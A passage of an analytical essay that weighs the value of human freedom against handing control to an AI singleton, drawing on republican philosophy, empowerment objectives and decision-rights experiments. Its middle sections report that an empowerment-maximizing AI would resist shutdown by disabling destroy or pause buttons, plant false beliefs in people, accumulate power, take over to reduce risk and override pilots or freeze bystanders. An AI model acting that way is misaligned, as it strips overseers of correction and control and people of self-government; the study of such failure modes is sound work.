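Even if every society involves some domination, a handover could still make it worse. Let f be the share of λ that free futures receive if people survive, and c the share that well-run control receives. In the running example, Keep scores 75 + 0.9fλ and Hand over scores 81 + 0.9cλ. If f is greater than c, Keep scores higher when λ is above about 6.7/(f − c). If free societies are only 70% free of domination and a singleton's subjects are not free of it at all, λ must exceed about 9.5. Simpson and Kolodny's criticism therefore makes a refusal harder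 to justify, but rules it out only if free societies are no freer of domination than the singleton's subjects.

Kolodny himself objects to inferiority rather than domination. As Pettit describes his view, one person subordinates another if she has more power or status and at least one of them responds to the difference, for example if the stronger person welcomes it or the weaker person fears it. Inferiority is less objectionable if it is brief, limited to some areas of life or easy to escape, but rule by a singleton would be none of these. Kolodny thinks that only individual humans can be superiors, however, so an AI could not subordinate anyone. He accepts that being subject to its power might be bad in some other way. On his view it would matter a great deal whether some people could give the AI orders, because if they could, everyone else might be subordinate to them.

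### When the chance of interference is zero

In expected utility theory, an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the total, however bad it is. This creates a problem for people who object even to a perfectly reliable ruler. Suppose that people have a welfare of 90 if their ruler leaves them alone and 0 if it turns on them, and that the probability of its turning on them is ε. Compare this with a free society that has a guaranteed welfare of 90 and a freedom weight λ of 20, for a total of 110. How much people lose by living under the ruler depends on how we count freedom:

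- **Welfare only:** if freedom has no value of its own, they lose 90 − 90(1 − ε) = 90ε.
- **Freedom as low probability:** if they keep their freedom unless the ruler actually interferes, they lose 110 − 110(1 − ε) = 110ε.
- **Freedom as non-domination:** if they have no freedom under the ruler in any case, they lose 110 − 90(1 − ε) = 20 + 90ε.

| ε | Welfare only | Freedom as low probability | Freedom as non-domination |
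|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 20.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 20.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If the ruler interferes with probability ε, and interference would lower the value of the outcome by L points, the expected loss is εL. For any finite L, however large, this loss falls to zero as ε does. Expected utility then includes a loss from living under the ruler only if the outcome includes the ruler's power itself.

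The possibility that the ruler could still interfere adds nothing to the expected loss if its probability is zero. An event can be possible and have a probability of zero. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, but the probability of this is zero. Some philosophers would give such events an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The expected loss would then be infinitesimal too, and even the slightest ordinary gain in welfare would outweigh it.

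The non-domination term still applies when the ruler never interferes, because the ruler has the power to interfere in every outcome where it is in charge. People who choose the ruler are therefore certain to live under that power. Redescribing outcomes to include this power makes freedom count and breaks no axiom of expected utility theory. Pettit's claim that power is an actual feature of the agent who has it gives republicans a reason to redescribe outcomes this way.

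In the running example, let ε be the chance of botched control after a handover and 1 − ε the chance of well-run control. If only free futures get λ, Hand over scores 90(1 − ε) and Keep scores 75 + 0.9λ. The λ needed to justify refusing a handover rises from about 6.7 when ε is 0.1 to about 15.7 when ε is 0.01, and to about 16.7 when ε is zero. Someone with a λ of 20 would refuse even a perfectly reliable ruler, by 93 points to 90. But if people under a ruler keep their freedom until it interferes, Hand over scores (90 + λ)(1 − ε). It then leads Keep by 6 points at ε = 0.1, whatever λ is, and by 15 + 0.1λ at ε = 0. Whether a person should accept a handover can therefore depend on the choice between Pettit's view and Carter and Kramer's.

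Nobody choosing a ruler could know that ε was zero. But the risk that the ruler turns cruel should be counted in the probabilities, and people's fear of it in the welfare figures. So to set λ properly, a person has to ask what she would give up to avoid a ruler she neither feared nor distrusted.

### Consent and the power to withdraw it

People choose a handover, whereas most slaves never chose slavery. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that even a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force. He thought society should normally let people act as they choose, both out of respect for their liberty and because a person's choice is evidence that the result suits him. But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, and his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him, because he cannot leave. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person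 be "free not to be free". He thought the same reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from.

An irrevocable handover resembles this contract, but it also binds people who never agreed to it, including everyone born later. Suppose a future lasts ten generations and λ is 20, divided equally among them. If the first generation chooses a permanent ruler, at most its own 2 points could count as freedom that people exercised, and even that is generous because that generation also lives under the ruler afterwards. If every generation could take authority back and decided not to, all 20 points could count.

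Moen retells Pettit's example of consent that does preserve freedom. A man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When he asks for it at once, she refuses. On Carter and Kramer's view she makes him unfree to open the cupboard, but on Pettit's view she does not, because she is following his instructions and he controls the arrangement. For this to hold, her willingness to do what he told her must not be a coincidence. An AI that people could dismiss at 24 hours' notice would be in the friend's position, and strictly speaking they would not have given it final authority.

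However, the power to dismiss the AI has to be real. Suppose a singleton promises to step down whenever people ask, and is certain to do so. People would still depend on its willingness to go, like slaves whose master would free anyone who asked. A republican would call this domination, because the singleton could change its mind and nobody could make it leave. On Carter and Kramer's view, people would be almost completely free, because they would be sure to regain authority if they wanted it. So whether a handover counts as revocable depends on the same dispute about probability and possibility.

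People might also lose the ability to use a power they still had. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and gradually places everyone under a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot make good decisions herself. People leave more and more decisions to the AI because it decides better, and they lose skills such as critical thinking for lack of practice. In the end they can either submit or decide for themselves and do worse. They might never vote for a permanent handover, but each year they would have more to lose by taking authority back.

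Approving of a ruler is different from controlling it. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) sets out a dilemma for Pettit. One option is to concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. People who sincerely welcomed a singleton would then be free under it. Sparrow could not accept this, because contentment does not make a pet free. The concession would also make freedom easy to fake, because a superintelligence could probably persuade people to approve of its rule.

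### A singleton that only sets the rules

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes how a powerful helper can also reduce freedom by helping so precisely that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. Suppose an AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000 and predicts that you will earn $999,750 without help. It gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so you would have had the same amount either way.

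Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that tops up your earnings to $1,000,000 with one that gives you a flat $1,000,000 regardless of what you earn. If you earn E, the first leaves you with $1,000,000 or E, whichever is greater, while the second leaves you with $1,000,000 + E. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as a $250 top-up, but the AI that gives it interferes less in the sense that every dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total.

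One can object that you did need to work for the money, because if you had taken the $250 gift and then done nothing, you would have had only $250. The disagreement is about what we hold fixed when we imagine you acting differently. Your work made almost all the difference if we hold the gift fixed, but none if we hold the AI's policy fixed. Yudkowsky defends people who care about the policy. He accepts that their utility then depends on how an AI reaches its decisions as well as what it does. To represent this preference, the description of an outcome must include what the AI would have done if people had chosen differently.

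Yudkowsky proposes that the superintelligence improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. People know that gravity has no exceptions, for example, so they design aeroplanes to deal with it instead of praying to be spared. Yudkowsky also compares such rules to legal precedent, which lets people plan by making court decisions predictable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more.

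A reader of *Free to Optimize* replied that rules good enough to improve on nature might be too complicated. They would have to respond to things people care about, such as pain or fairness, and applying them might itself require intelligence. People would then still be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky acknowledges that human law already falls short of his standard, since nobody can know all the regulations that apply today.

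Under a singleton that only sets rules, even simple ones, people could steer their own lives but would still be dominated. They steer their lives if the future would have been different had they chosen differently. They are dominated if it would have been different had the ruler wanted something else, and they could not have prevented this. The singleton could prevent the destructive competition that leads the writer Scott Alexander to favour a benevolent ruler, and still let people's choices shape their lives. But it could change the rules at any time, and it would decide when people no longer needed it. They would be free in Pettit's sense only after it had gone.

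Suppose someone values both kinds of freedom and divides a total λ of 20 between them, with s for steering and the rest for freedom from domination. Suppose also that well-run control takes the form Yudkowsky describes. With the original probabilities, Keep scores 75 + 0.9 × 20 = 93 and Hand over scores 81 + 0.9s. Hand over scores higher if s is above about 13.3, so she should accept this singleton only if more than two thirds of the value she places on freedom is for having her choices matter rather than for having no master.

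## Giving an AI the goal of keeping people free

Yudkowsky's singleton would let people's choices shape their lives, but someone would have to program it to do so, using a definition of freedom that a machine can compute. Several AI researchers have tried to write one. We can use their attempts to test whether F, the amount of freedom in U = W + λF, can be defined precisely, and to work out what an AI would do if it maximized only F.

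### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a goal that would suit any animal or robot. A bacterium needs sugar, a chimpanzee benefits from status and a person from money, and all of these let their owner do more things. The measure they proposed treats an agent's actions as a message that it sends through the world to its own sensors. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that a later sensor reading S reveals about the preceding sequence of actions A. Empowerment is the largest value this can take, over all the ways p(a) of choosing the actions:

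E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two readings, its empowerment is one bit.

A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, works through an example on an endless grid. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, and it senses its own position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment over five steps is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some of these cells and can lower empowerment to 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can see and push can raise it to 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. If a predator eats the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

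When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. It therefore shares the main fault of counting options, which is that a useless outcome adds as much as a useful one. It does settle one question about the free but failed future, because extinction leaves nobody with any empowerment.

### From robots to the people around them

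*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggests that robots should protect people's empowerment as well as their own. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid robots to harm people, but robots have trouble interpreting a word like "harm". A robot can estimate empowerment without interpreting such words, using only a model of what actions lead to. Salge and Polani offered the idea as a rule of thumb to supplement a robot's main task, not as a complete ethics.

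*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea against the usual method, in which a robot guesses what a person wants and helps her get it. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid, and the robot can move them. A robot that treated every cell as a possible goal got her to her real goal in 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on top of it. A robot that increased her empowerment succeeded every time, although she took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.3. Guessing worked better when the robot considered only two goals and one of them was right.

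Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot that did not know where the landing site was. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a small reward for keeping the craft controllable.

Empowerment measures what a person could do, but it is slow to compute. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. The paper proves that maximizing effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward over the long run, assuming that they are roughly rational, can eventually reach any state, and have goals spread evenly over all states. The guarantee covers an average over possible goals, so a particular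 person may still do badly at her own goal.

### Heitzig and Potham's objective

Neither version of empowerment measures whether people can get what they might want, or combines the power of many people. Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that does both in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their August 2026 follow-up, derives most of the objective's formulas from axioms. The AI calculates the value of a situation in four steps.

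A goal is any set of states of the world that a person might want. For each possible goal g, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes, the AI's own behaviour and what other people do, averaged over the goals those other people might have. The AI does not try to find out which goals people have.

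**One person's power.** Her power in bits is I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. If she can choose between two certain results, her power is log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, one leading to a or b and the other to c or d, it is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases. The larger exponent makes the measure risk-averse, because squaring reduces a probability of ½ to ¼ but leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

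The power of everyone together is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is a person's power in bits, the sum runs over people, and ξ is positive. With ξ = 1, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−I) to the sum, which halves with every extra bit she has. An extra bit therefore raises P most when it goes to whoever has least. If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits.

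This comes close to protecting everybody's last real choice. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for cutting someone from one bit to zero. But if three people have one bit each, the AI could take away one person's only choice and more than make up for it by raising the other two above two bits each. To rule out such a trade when k other people gain, ξ must be at least log₂ (k + 1), which is about 33 for a population of eight billion.

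**Power over time and under uncertainty.** Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ],

where Pₜ is P at time t, γ is a discount factor below 1, and η and ρ are positive. The penalty for a moment of low power is again large, so the AI prefers steady power to a peak followed by a collapse, and safe prospects to risky ones. The 2025 objective has this structure with ρ = 1. The axioms do not force this aversion on anyone. For both time and uncertainty they also allow a neutral formula and one that favours extremes, and Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious one because they wanted an AI that avoids disempowering people.

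The AI then maximizes L "softly", meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes another, with odds that depend on how much worse the other is. An action that leads to one more bit of long-term power than an alternative is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, or 32 times when β is 5. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss subtle aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it without restraint might drive those aspects to terrible values.

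### What such an AI would do

An AI that maximized plain empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where b measures how reliably a person picks the option she wants. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. Beyond that number, she would lose more from her mistakes than she would gain from the extra options.

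The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958, so the AI asks once. In the 2025 paper it asks twice, because the formula leaves out the discount for delay when everything goes right the first time. The AI would also make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

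Some of the behaviour is less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to cooperate less. It might also gain more power than it gives people, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

The only experiment is small. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot did not know what her goal was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour without any guess about what the person wants, but the experiment involved one person, one door and no conflict. The 2026 paper reports no experiments.

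### Taking control to protect freedom

The spacecraft copilot is a simple case of an AI taking control from a person in order to preserve that person's control. When Du and colleagues gave the controllability reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, while one that has landed has no options left. This kept the pilot's options open but prevented the pilot from choosing any of them.

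Heitzig and Potham's AI avoids this failure, because a goal that people can never attain adds nothing to their power. But it has a reason to resist being switched off, since people would then lose its help. That reason holds however good their judgement is, unlike in the off-switch game, where a robot resists when it thinks people judge badly. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI would usually disable a button that destroys it and leave a pause button working, unless people would pause it too often or depend on it too much.

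They illustrate this with a person who has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. In their simulation, the AI leaves the pause button working if the chance that she wants it paused at any given step is below about 1 in 11. However, the calculation treats bits as if they were numbers of options. In the objective itself, bits are exponents, so the AI leaves the button working only if a pause is much less likely. If ξ = η = 1 and the penalty for an ordinary step without the button is one unit, the button adds one bit, which reduces the penalty by half a unit per step, but the penalty for each paused step is 512 units. The AI therefore disables the button if the chance of a pause is above about 1 in 1,000, and this threshold falls as the AI's help adds more power.

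Aversion to risk favours a takeover as well. Suppose everyone in a free society can attain 1,024 different goals (10 bits), but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves each survivor with only one. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, and looking at a single moment, the expected penalty per person is 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101, the same as if everyone were certain to have 3.3 bits. An AI that could eliminate the risk of disaster by ruling people itself would do so even if it left each person only ten attainable goals, 99% fewer than in the free society.

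The formula doesn't penalize this, because it measures what people would manage to attain given how the AI will actually behave. An AI that could stop them but never will does not lower that measure. The objective therefore fits Carter and Kramer's view, and an AI that pursued it would not treat domination as a loss in itself. "The AI no longer exists" can be one of the goals people might have, but only one among many. Heitzig and Potham suggest a remedy for dependence: making the AI plan as if it might break down or turn against people at any time. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage alone, but not to let them dismiss it.

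The formula also assumes a fixed list of people. Every person on the list adds a penalty, however powerful she is, so a birth lowers P unless the child makes others more powerful. The value of extinction depends on whether the dead stay on the list. If they stay, with zero bits each, extinction is a catastrophe. If they are removed, the sum is empty and P is infinite, which makes extinction the best possible outcome. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics may arise in large settings, and this one would have to be solved before anyone used the objective to choose between futures.

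### When one person's freedom limits another's

Most AI systems serve a particular user, and increasing that user's freedom can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

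| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harming people was never the assistant's goal. In some layouts it stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left her trapped in a corner that was of no use to the user. The goal-inferring assistant froze her whenever she moved near the user, probably because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment-maximizing assistant modeled the bystander as moving at random, which may be why it had less reason to freeze her. So a more capable assistant can be much worse for bystanders if it has the wrong objective, but it does not have to be worse.

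Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A fair sum does not remove the conflict, because some choices can be made only once for everybody. If Ann is free to dam a river, Ben is not free to keep it wild. We can apply Heitzig and Potham's formula to this case by assuming that Ann and Ben are each equally likely to want either result, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

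| Who decides | Ann's power | Ben's power | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | −1.32 |
| The AI, once and for all | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The winner of a coin toss | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.83 |

If Ann decides, Ben gets what he wants half the time whatever he does, so his power is log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1. If the AI fixes the result, one of his possible goals is certain to be met and the other is impossible, so his power is log₂ (1 + 0) = 0. With the toss, each of them gets their way three quarters of the time. The formula sensibly ranks sharing the decision above giving it to Ann, but it also ranks letting the AI decide above letting Ann decide.

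With five or more voters, the decree scores higher than democracy. If 101 people vote on the river and each is equally likely to want either result, a given voter gets her way about 54% of the time. Her power is log₂ (2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78, compared with 0 under the decree. An AI given this objective, which is meant to protect human freedom, would therefore decide the question itself instead of letting people vote.

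The preference for reliability causes this, because voters cannot predict one another and a decree is certain. An exponent closer to 1 would reverse the ranking, but with 101 voters it would have to be below about 1.12, and lower still with more voters. Heitzig and Potham mention a better solution in a footnote, which is to measure the power of groups as well as individuals. The voters together can bring about either result, so as a group they have one bit of power under a vote and none under a decree. Designers would then have to decide which groups count and how much, and giving enough weight to humanity as a whole would amount to valuing self-government separately.

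### Changing what people want

An AI that maximized satisfaction could succeed by making people easier to satisfy. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a human version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Preferences that shrink to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences. Sen made the related point that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want little in order to get by, and then report that they are content. If satisfaction is the measure, a ruler who has crushed people's hopes can score as well as one who has fulfilled them.

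Heitzig and Potham's objective removes an AI's most direct incentive to change what people want. Suppose an AI can provide a but not b, and people want b. If the AI's goal is to maximize satisfaction, it benefits from persuading them to want a instead. Heitzig and Potham's sum counts both a and b whether or not anybody wants them, so persuasion doesn't change the total, and the AI can raise it only by making b attainable.

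Effective empowerment lacks this protection because it depends on what people actually do. Suppose a person can choose between two doors that lead to different places. If she is equally likely to take either, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If she knows what she wants and takes the left door 99% of the time, it is about 0.08 bits. An AI that maximized effective empowerment would have an incentive to make her less decided. Klyubin and colleagues' original measure gives her 1 bit in both cases, because it measures only what she could do.

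Because the AI ignores people's actual wishes, it counts being able to cure a disease and being able to rearrange some pebbles as one goal each, so trivial goals could far outnumber important ones. Somebody has to decide which goals to list and how finely to divide them, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor or manipulated list would distort the result. They also suggest a compromise in which the AI learns what people want and gives likelier goals more weight. This would make the AI more useful, but it would bring back the incentive to change people's minds, because the AI could raise their measured power by getting them to want whatever was already easy to attain.

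### Whether this is expected-utility maximization

Much of Heitzig and Potham's objective fits expected utility theory. If we treat the power people have at each moment as part of the outcome, we can give a whole history the utility −(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ. For any ρ, an AI that ranks prospects by L then ranks them by expected utility. With ρ = 1, the utilities of successive moments add up, so the AI can plan one step at a time using a Bellman equation, which values each state by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. With any other ρ, the risks worth taking depend on how much power people have already lost, so an AI that considered only the future might abandon a plan it had earlier judged best.

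The goal departs from expected utility theory earlier, in how it measures one person's power. Heitzig and Potham compare raising C to the power ζ with rank-dependent utility theory, a rival to expected utility in which people transform probabilities before using them. In the river example, Ben has 0 bits of power if the dam is certain or if the wild river is certain, but −1 if a coin toss decides between them. The independence axiom requires the toss to be exactly as good as either certain outcome, so this measure violates it. Machina's mother violates it in the opposite direction, by preferring the toss.

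As before, including the process in the outcome removes the breach. But the mother had to include only how she made her decision, whereas Ben's power depends on what would have happened if he had pursued each of his possible goals, including how the AI would have responded. The utility of a history therefore depends on the AI's whole policy, and two histories with the same events can have different utilities, as in Yudkowsky's example of the top-up to a million dollars.

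Soft maximization is a separate, deliberate departure from expected-utility maximization. With β = 5 and two actions that differ by one bit, the AI takes the worse one about 3% of the time, which an expected-utility maximizer would never do. The designers accept these worse choices because they do not fully trust their own measure of freedom.

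## What people give up to decide for themselves

Nothing so far determines how large the freedom weight λ should be. One way to estimate it is to measure the control premium, which is the expected payoff people give up to decide things for themselves. This is hard because people also keep decisions for other reasons. They may think they would decide better than anyone else, distrust whoever would take over, or dislike the risk. For a handover, these reasons belong in the probabilities and the welfare figures, so an experiment helps estimate λ only if it separates them from the value people place on deciding for themselves.

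### Separating a decision from its payoff

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do this with a two-part experiment. In the first part, a "principal" has the right to make a decision and can pass it to an "agent". Whoever ends up with the right picks one of two risky projects and an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. Higher effort costs more. The principal also sets a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent has chosen at least that much, he gets the right, and otherwise she keeps it. She doesn't know what he has chosen, so she does best to set the minimum at the point where keeping the right and giving it up are equally good for her.

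In one of the ten games, the principal gets 180 points if her preferred project succeeds, 140 if the agent's does and 100 if the chosen project fails. An effort of E gives the project an E% chance of success and costs 0.01E² points. If she keeps the decision and cares only about her average earnings, her best effort is 40, which earns her 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116 points. If the agent decides, picks his own project and also puts in 40, she earns 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116, because he pays for the effort. She should therefore set the minimum effort she will accept from him at 40. If she sets it at 60, she treats an average of 124 points without the decision as no better than 116 with it, so the decision itself seems to be worth 8 points to her.

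She might also have chosen 60 because of her attitude to risk or because she cares what the agent earns. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues account for these motives by turning each principal's choices into two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she kept the right, and the delegation lottery has those she would face if an agent took over with exactly her minimum effort. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received. The principal isn't told where the lotteries came from, and she states the smallest sure amount she would accept in place of each.

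Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings also affect these amounts, but now she has no decision to keep or give up. In the first part, keeping the decision and delegating it were equally good to her at the minimum effort she set. If she now values the delegation lottery more highly than the other lottery, the difference is what the right to decide was worth to her.

In a 2020 paper also titled *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter report that the average premium in the original experiment was 16.7% of the value of the control lottery. They repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 new principals and found a premium of 17.0%. In the game above, a principal with a premium of that size would set the minimum effort at nearly 90 instead of 40.

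In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) found that people gave up more to keep a decision for themselves when more money was at stake and when their interests were more closely aligned with those of the agent who would otherwise decide. If people kept decisions because they distrusted the agent's goals, they should have given up less when the agent wanted the same thing they did. People may therefore be reluctant to hand a decision even to an AI whose goals match their own.

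### Betting on oneself

In a second experiment, described in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware (Owens et al., 2012, working paper). Most of them first looked at each question on their own quiz and their partner's for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would get it right. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Each participant then chose ten times between two bets, one paying $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and the other paying $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly.

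When a participant chose whether to bet on herself or her partner, the screen showed her earlier estimates of each one's chances. If she bet on herself despite giving her partner the better chance, she was knowingly giving up expected money. Overconfidence could not explain this choice, because it would already have raised her estimate of her own chances.

Owens and colleagues report that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Given their own estimates, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to maximize expected money. On average, they were willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control. The range reflects two ways of estimating how much each person would give up, which gave $0.62 and $1.19 in the working paper.

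People differed widely around this average. By the more conservative method, Owens and colleagues found that 45 of the 69 participants who chose consistently had no premium. Another 18 gave up an average of about $3 to bet on themselves, and 6 gave up money to avoid it. A single λ for everyone would therefore misrepresent most of these participants. Nearly everyone also took the better bet when the two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, so even people who liked control would give it up for a large enough gain, as someone with a finite λ would.

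Owens and colleagues suspected that their method understated the premium, because people may be embarrassed to contradict an estimate shown on their screen. A separate group of 22 people saw the questions but made no estimates, and bet on themselves more often. Without their estimates, however, one cannot tell how much of the difference was due to overconfidence.

The experiment is also only loosely about making decisions. Neri and Rommeswinkel point out that a participant who bet on her partner gave him no authority. He answered the same question either way, without knowing that her money depended on it.

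### What people are paying for

Someone who keeps a decision gets to choose for herself, may gain influence over other people, and stops them from influencing what happens to her. Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to find out which of these three things people value. They define a person's freedom as the mutual information between her preferences and what happens to her, which is like empowerment but with preferences in place of actions. Power is the mutual information between her preferences and what happens to others, and interference is the mutual information between other people's preferences and what happens to her. They add one of these quantities, multiplied by a personal weight, to her expected utility, so their model has the same form as U = W + λF.

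They tested the model on 244 students in Cologne, who played a card game in pairs. Player 1 bid for the right to choose between two cards, one of which paid her more. If her bid was high enough, she learned which card was better for her, chose it and paid a randomly drawn fee no higher than her bid. Otherwise Player 2 chose a card without knowing which one paid Player 1 more. If the good card paid 75 points and the bad one 25, winning the right gave Player 1 75 points before the fee, and losing it gave her 50 on average. A risk-neutral player who cared only about money would therefore bid 25.

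Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk with separate lottery questions. Even with risk attitudes accounted for, players overbid by an average of about 20% of the difference between the good and bad payoffs. In the example, that would be an extra 10 points.

To find out why players overbid, the experimenters varied what the winning bidder gained. In some rounds, the winner's choice of card could not affect Player 2's payoff, but players bid about as much as in comparable rounds where it could, so power over others seems to have mattered little. In another version, the winner's box held only one card, which was sure to be good for her. Winning gave her no choice and only stopped Player 2 from choosing for her, but players still overbid by about the same amount. By one standard statistical criterion, a dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of players,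 depending on the version of the game. Ordinary expected utility best explained the bids of most of the others.

Players paid no more for two cards than for one, which counts against the view that having more options is good in itself. But the game was a weak test of that view. One card was plainly better, so the choice involved no deliberation and expressed nothing about the player.

*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) used Bartling and colleagues' method but reached a different conclusion. It analysed the choices of 274 principals at universities in France and Japan. Some could delegate to a human agent, others to a simple computer program, or bot, and others to a bot that decided on behalf of a passive human. The average premium ranged from 13% to 25% across countries and kinds of agent, and 89% of principals had a positive premium.

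Ferreira and colleagues then compared the three versions. A principal facing only a bot has no other person to be independent of or to have power over, so they attributed the whole premium in this version to "self-reliance", the desire to carry out one's own decision. A principal facing a bot that acts for a passive human also has power over that human. With a human agent, the principal can also value independence from the agent's decisions. Subtracting one version's premium from another's therefore gives the value of each motive in points.

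| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence from another person | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ferreira and colleagues suggest one reason their results differ from Neri and Rommeswinkel's. The principals in Ferreira's experiment chose a project and an effort level before learning who would decide, and the wish to carry out that choice may have crowded out the wish for independence. In the card game, players bid before they knew which card they wanted.

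The name "self-reliance" may also be too specific. It covers every reason people might have to keep a decision when no other person is involved, and Ferreira and colleagues tested only some of the alternative explanations. They ran extra treatments to check whether people simply disliked leaving things to chance, and found no significant effect.

The disagreement affects which kind of singleton people would resist. If they want to carry out their own decisions, a singleton that let them run their own lives would preserve most of what they value. If they dislike interference, they would object to a ruler whose own preferences shaped their future. But neither experiment tested for domination in Pettit's sense. A ruler that always did what people wanted would not interfere at all by Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure, because its own preferences would make no difference. Pettit would still call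 those people unfree, because the ruler could interfere if it chose to. A test for domination would have to give someone a power to interfere that participants knew he would never use, and ask what they would pay to remove it.

### Delegating to machines

In Ferreira and colleagues' results, principals in France gave up an average of about 41 points to keep a decision from a human agent and 37 to keep it from a bot. In Japan, the averages were about 19 points with a human and 41 with a bot. This is some evidence that people still value control when the alternative is a machine with no will of its own.

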